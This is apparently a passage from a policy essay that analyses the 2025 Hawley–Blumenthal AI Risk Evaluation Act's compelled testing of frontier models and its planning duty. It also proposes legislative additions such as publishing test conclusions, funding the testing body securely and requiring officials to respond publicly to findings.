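A testing law can itself require officials to prepare for licensing. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025, though Congress has not passed it. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights.

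Under the bill, no one could release a covered model outside the company without complying. The bill has no approval step or pass mark, although Biometric Update called this requirement "pre-market approvals". A developer that had complied could release its model whatever the test found, so the bill is close to pure compelled testing. However, it sets no point at which a developer has finished taking part, so a worried official might be able to delay a release by asking for more material.

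Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would draw on the test results and recommend "evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". It would also suggest any organisational or funding changes the new system might need, such as a new agency. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year while the programme lasted.

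In the model's terms, the plan should raise readiness, because legislators would have something to work from when they had a chance to act. It might also protect demand. Sponsors would find it harder to present testing as the complete answer if the law itself required a plan for what should follow, and each update to the plan would give a committee a reason to hold a hearing.

The bill would not require Congress to vote on the plan. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, was therefore too confident in predicting that the scheme was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". Congress never adopted the federal licensing that James Garfield of the Bureau of Corporations recommended in 1904.

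The schedule is also tight. If the programme opened on the 90th day, officials would have 270 days to test models, learn from the results and design a regulatory system. The bill provides no new money for this work. The computing threshold could also become outdated, because the secretary could change it only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the new definition.

The sponsors promised that the programme would inform the public, but the bill calls for classified testing. Participants receive the test reports and Congress receives the plan, and the bill does not require either to be published. A developer could ignore a warning without voters learning of it.

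Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted by Biometric Update, wanted lawmakers to combine testing before release with reports of harmful events afterwards. These reports would reveal dangers that the tests missed and let officials check whether a model that caused harm had done badly in its test. The bill would not create a standing system for reporting such events.

### Raising readiness without lowering demand

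A founding statute would protect a testing body from the kind of redirection CAISI went through. But legislators can point to a statute as proof that they have dealt with the problem, so on its own it may reduce demand for further legislation. The planning duty in the 2025 bill is a sensible way to limit this effect. Congress could also require the plan to include draft legislation, which would save time in a crisis.

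Protected publication is probably the most valuable addition, because a public record of the testers' conclusions can raise both readiness and demand. Congress could set a deadline for the testing body to publish its conclusion about each model, and require officials who want to withhold a conclusion to explain why in writing to a congressional committee. Publication can also lower demand if the reports show, year after year, that developers fixed every serious problem, which would be a better reason not to pass a licensing law than ignorance of the test results.

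Secure funding raises readiness and probably has little effect on demand, since few voters follow an agency's budget. Congress could appropriate money for several years at a time, or charge developers a fee fixed by law. Dedicated income attracts less attention from officials looking for savings, but it can run short. Shortfalls in Social Security's dedicated funds helped force Congress to change the programme in 1977 and 1983. Fees from about five frontier developers would be less predictable than a payroll tax, so the testing body would need a reserve or a guaranteed minimum.

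Congress could also require a review after any serious incident and let the testing law expire unless renewed, as the 2025 bill would after seven years. It could also put a time limit on any override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft with a three-year limit.

Finally, the law should name someone who has to respond to the findings. For example, it could require the commerce secretary to reply publicly when testers report a serious danger, either before the model is released or, if it is already out, within a few days. A reply months later would be of little use, because the developer might have replaced the model by then. The secretary would have to say whether the government agrees with the testers, what it has asked the developer to do, and whether it has any legal power to enforce that request.

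Some secretaries would issue bland reassurances, but this would be harder if the testers' conclusion was also public. A secretary who agreed that a model was dangerous would have to admit in writing that the law provided no way to stop it.
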